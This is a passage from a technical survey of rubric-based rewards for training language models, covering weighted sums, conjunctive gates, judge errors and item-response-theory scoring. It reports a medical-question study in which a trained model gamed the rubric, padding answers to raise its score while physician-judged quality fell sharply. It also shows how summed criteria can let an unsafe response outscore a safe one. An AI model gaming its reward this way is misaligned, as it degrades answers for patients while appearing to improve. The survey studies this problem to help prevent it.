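When both weights are 1, the exponent of the reference policy is −1, which gives the division above. When both are one half, the reference policy drops out, but each reward counts only half as much. Hamidieh and colleagues use the formula to predict the result of training on a new reward without training on it. When the new reward was a weighted sum of old ones, their predictions recovered most of the gain in reward that training would have achieved. The formula is exact only if each policy is optimal, and applying it token by token, as they do for language models, is a further approximation. It holds whether the rewards are log-odds, log-probabilities or utilities, so developers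 can't use it to decide which of these to add.

### When easy points replace the essential ones

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts. A weighted sum treats the criteria as utilities, so meeting one criterion can make up for failing another.

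*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions. The model's score on detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The incentive to add items was visible before training, when naming an extra relevant item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

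Requiring a response to meet every criterion changes this incentive. Suppose a policy meets three criteria independently, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the reward is a sum that gives each criterion a weight of one third, raising any of the probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected reward. If the reward is 1 for meeting all three and 0 otherwise, raising the 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.081, but raising a 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.009.

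Sorting the same medical criteria into groups, each of which counted only if all its criteria held, raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9. A fuller version, which rewrote the groups and added conditions that void them, reached 36.8. But giving partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and having the judge give one overall score for the whole list reached 36.7. Requiring every criterion in a group to hold therefore wasn't essential, as long as the criteria weren't scored and summed one by one. All of these scores stayed below the untrained model's 54.1. On writing tasks, simply summing the criteria raised the corresponding score by 16 points, so letting criteria make up for one another isn't always harmful.

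A sum can also discourage such trades if each utility flattens above a satisfactory level. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) doubled harmlessness scores below a threshold of 0, replaced those above it with log(score + 1), and left helpfulness scores unchanged. Excluding ties, a language model judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons, and more helpful in 52%. The plain sum weighted both scores equally and was the only baseline, so some of the gain may come from giving harmlessness more weight. The threshold of 0 is also arbitrary for Bradley-Terry scores.

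Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that average a judge's log-odds for each criterion. With one 7-billion-parameter judge, responses that met a criterion scored 22 higher on average than responses that didn't, a factor of over 3 billion in the odds. This gap varied widely between criteria, so the criteria with the largest gaps dominated the average. Rescaling the scores to equalize the gaps, even with true labels, lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75% to 70%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies its noise. Clipping extreme scores worked better.

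### When one faulty criterion blocks a good response

Conjunctions are vulnerable to an error in judging any one criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response passes a list of ten criteria 60% of the time and a list of thirty 21% of the time.

The damage depends on which responses the faulty criterion fails. If it gives every response a 0.001 chance of passing, each log p reward drops by 6.9 and the optimal KL-regularized policy doesn't change. With pass-or-fail verdicts, every response would get a reward of 0, and the policy would learn nothing. If the criterion wrongly gives 0.001 only to the best response and 1 to the others, the log p reward makes that response 1,000 times less likely with beta at 1. In a weighted sum of probabilities, the response's reward would drop by no more than that criterion's weight.

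Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested a softer rule for criteria that depend on one another, as when credit for using evidence should depend on the facts being right. Suppose the judge gives a response a 0.9 chance of using evidence well but only a 0.3 chance of being factually right. A plain sum counts the evidence criterion as 0.9, and a strict gate counts it as 0. Their method keeps a fifth of the credit if the facts are wrong, which gives 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. Averaged over three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with strict gates and 72.6 with the softer rule. The detailed medical rubrics on which scores rose while answers got worse came from one of these benchmarks, HealthBench, so the lower score with strict gates doesn't show that the answers were worse.

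Other methods fall between a sum and a conjunction. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum but sets it to zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of items, sets a minimum for each score and then takes the geometric mean. With a minimum of 0.01, scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a geometric mean of 0.22 instead of 0. *RAR^2* (2026) has a judge repeat its verdicts and keeps only the criteria that consistently separate responses. This removes noisy criteria, but a criterion that consistently rewards the wrong thing would remain.

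### Verdicts as answers on a test

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use the verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. Item response theory is a method for scoring tests whose questions differ in difficulty. Their model gives a response of quality z the following probability of meeting criterion j:

P(pass) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and training updates the network as the policy changes. The model multiplies a single normal prior for z, with mean 0, by the probabilities of all the verdicts. The reward is the most probable value of z.

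Suppose a rubric has an easy criterion with b = 0 and a hard one with b = 2, both with a = 1, and the prior has variance 1. The table compares the rewards from the normal curve with those from a logistic curve, which uses the sigmoid in place of Φ.

| Criteria met | Number met | Reward, logistic curve | Reward, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Hard only | 1 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
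| Easy only | 1 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.46 | −0.52 |

With the logistic curve, changing a failure to a pass adds a(z − b) to the log-likelihood. The part that depends on z is the same for easy and hard criteria, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria tie when a is equal. With the normal curve, an unexpected pass on a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality. On medical prompts, the normal curve separated 83% of the pairs that had tied on the number of criteria met, and it never reversed the order of the other pairs. But it predicted the verdicts only slightly better than the logistic curve, scoring 87.1% against 86.3% on a measure where guessing gets 50%, so these results are only a mild reason to prefer it.

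On average across four datasets, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the usual weighted sum. In medicine and science, the gains on hard criteria were 2.8 to 5.6 points. With two other models, the average differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points, and each setup had only one training run, so the overall advantage is uncertain. The method also saves computation by judging only the criteria whose verdicts should be most informative about quality, given the current estimates. Judging half the criteria this way gave an average score within 0.1 points of the one from the usual sum using all the criteria.

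The model assumes that verdicts are independent once we know z. In the experiments, the estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. The rest was concentrated among criteria with similar wording, so near-duplicate criteria can still count too much.

The model also assumes that all the criteria measure one quality, so passing some can make up for failing others. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, all with a = 1 and b = 0, and one of them is about safety. A response that fails only the safety criterion gets a reward of 1.01, while a safe response that fails two other criteria gets 0.70.
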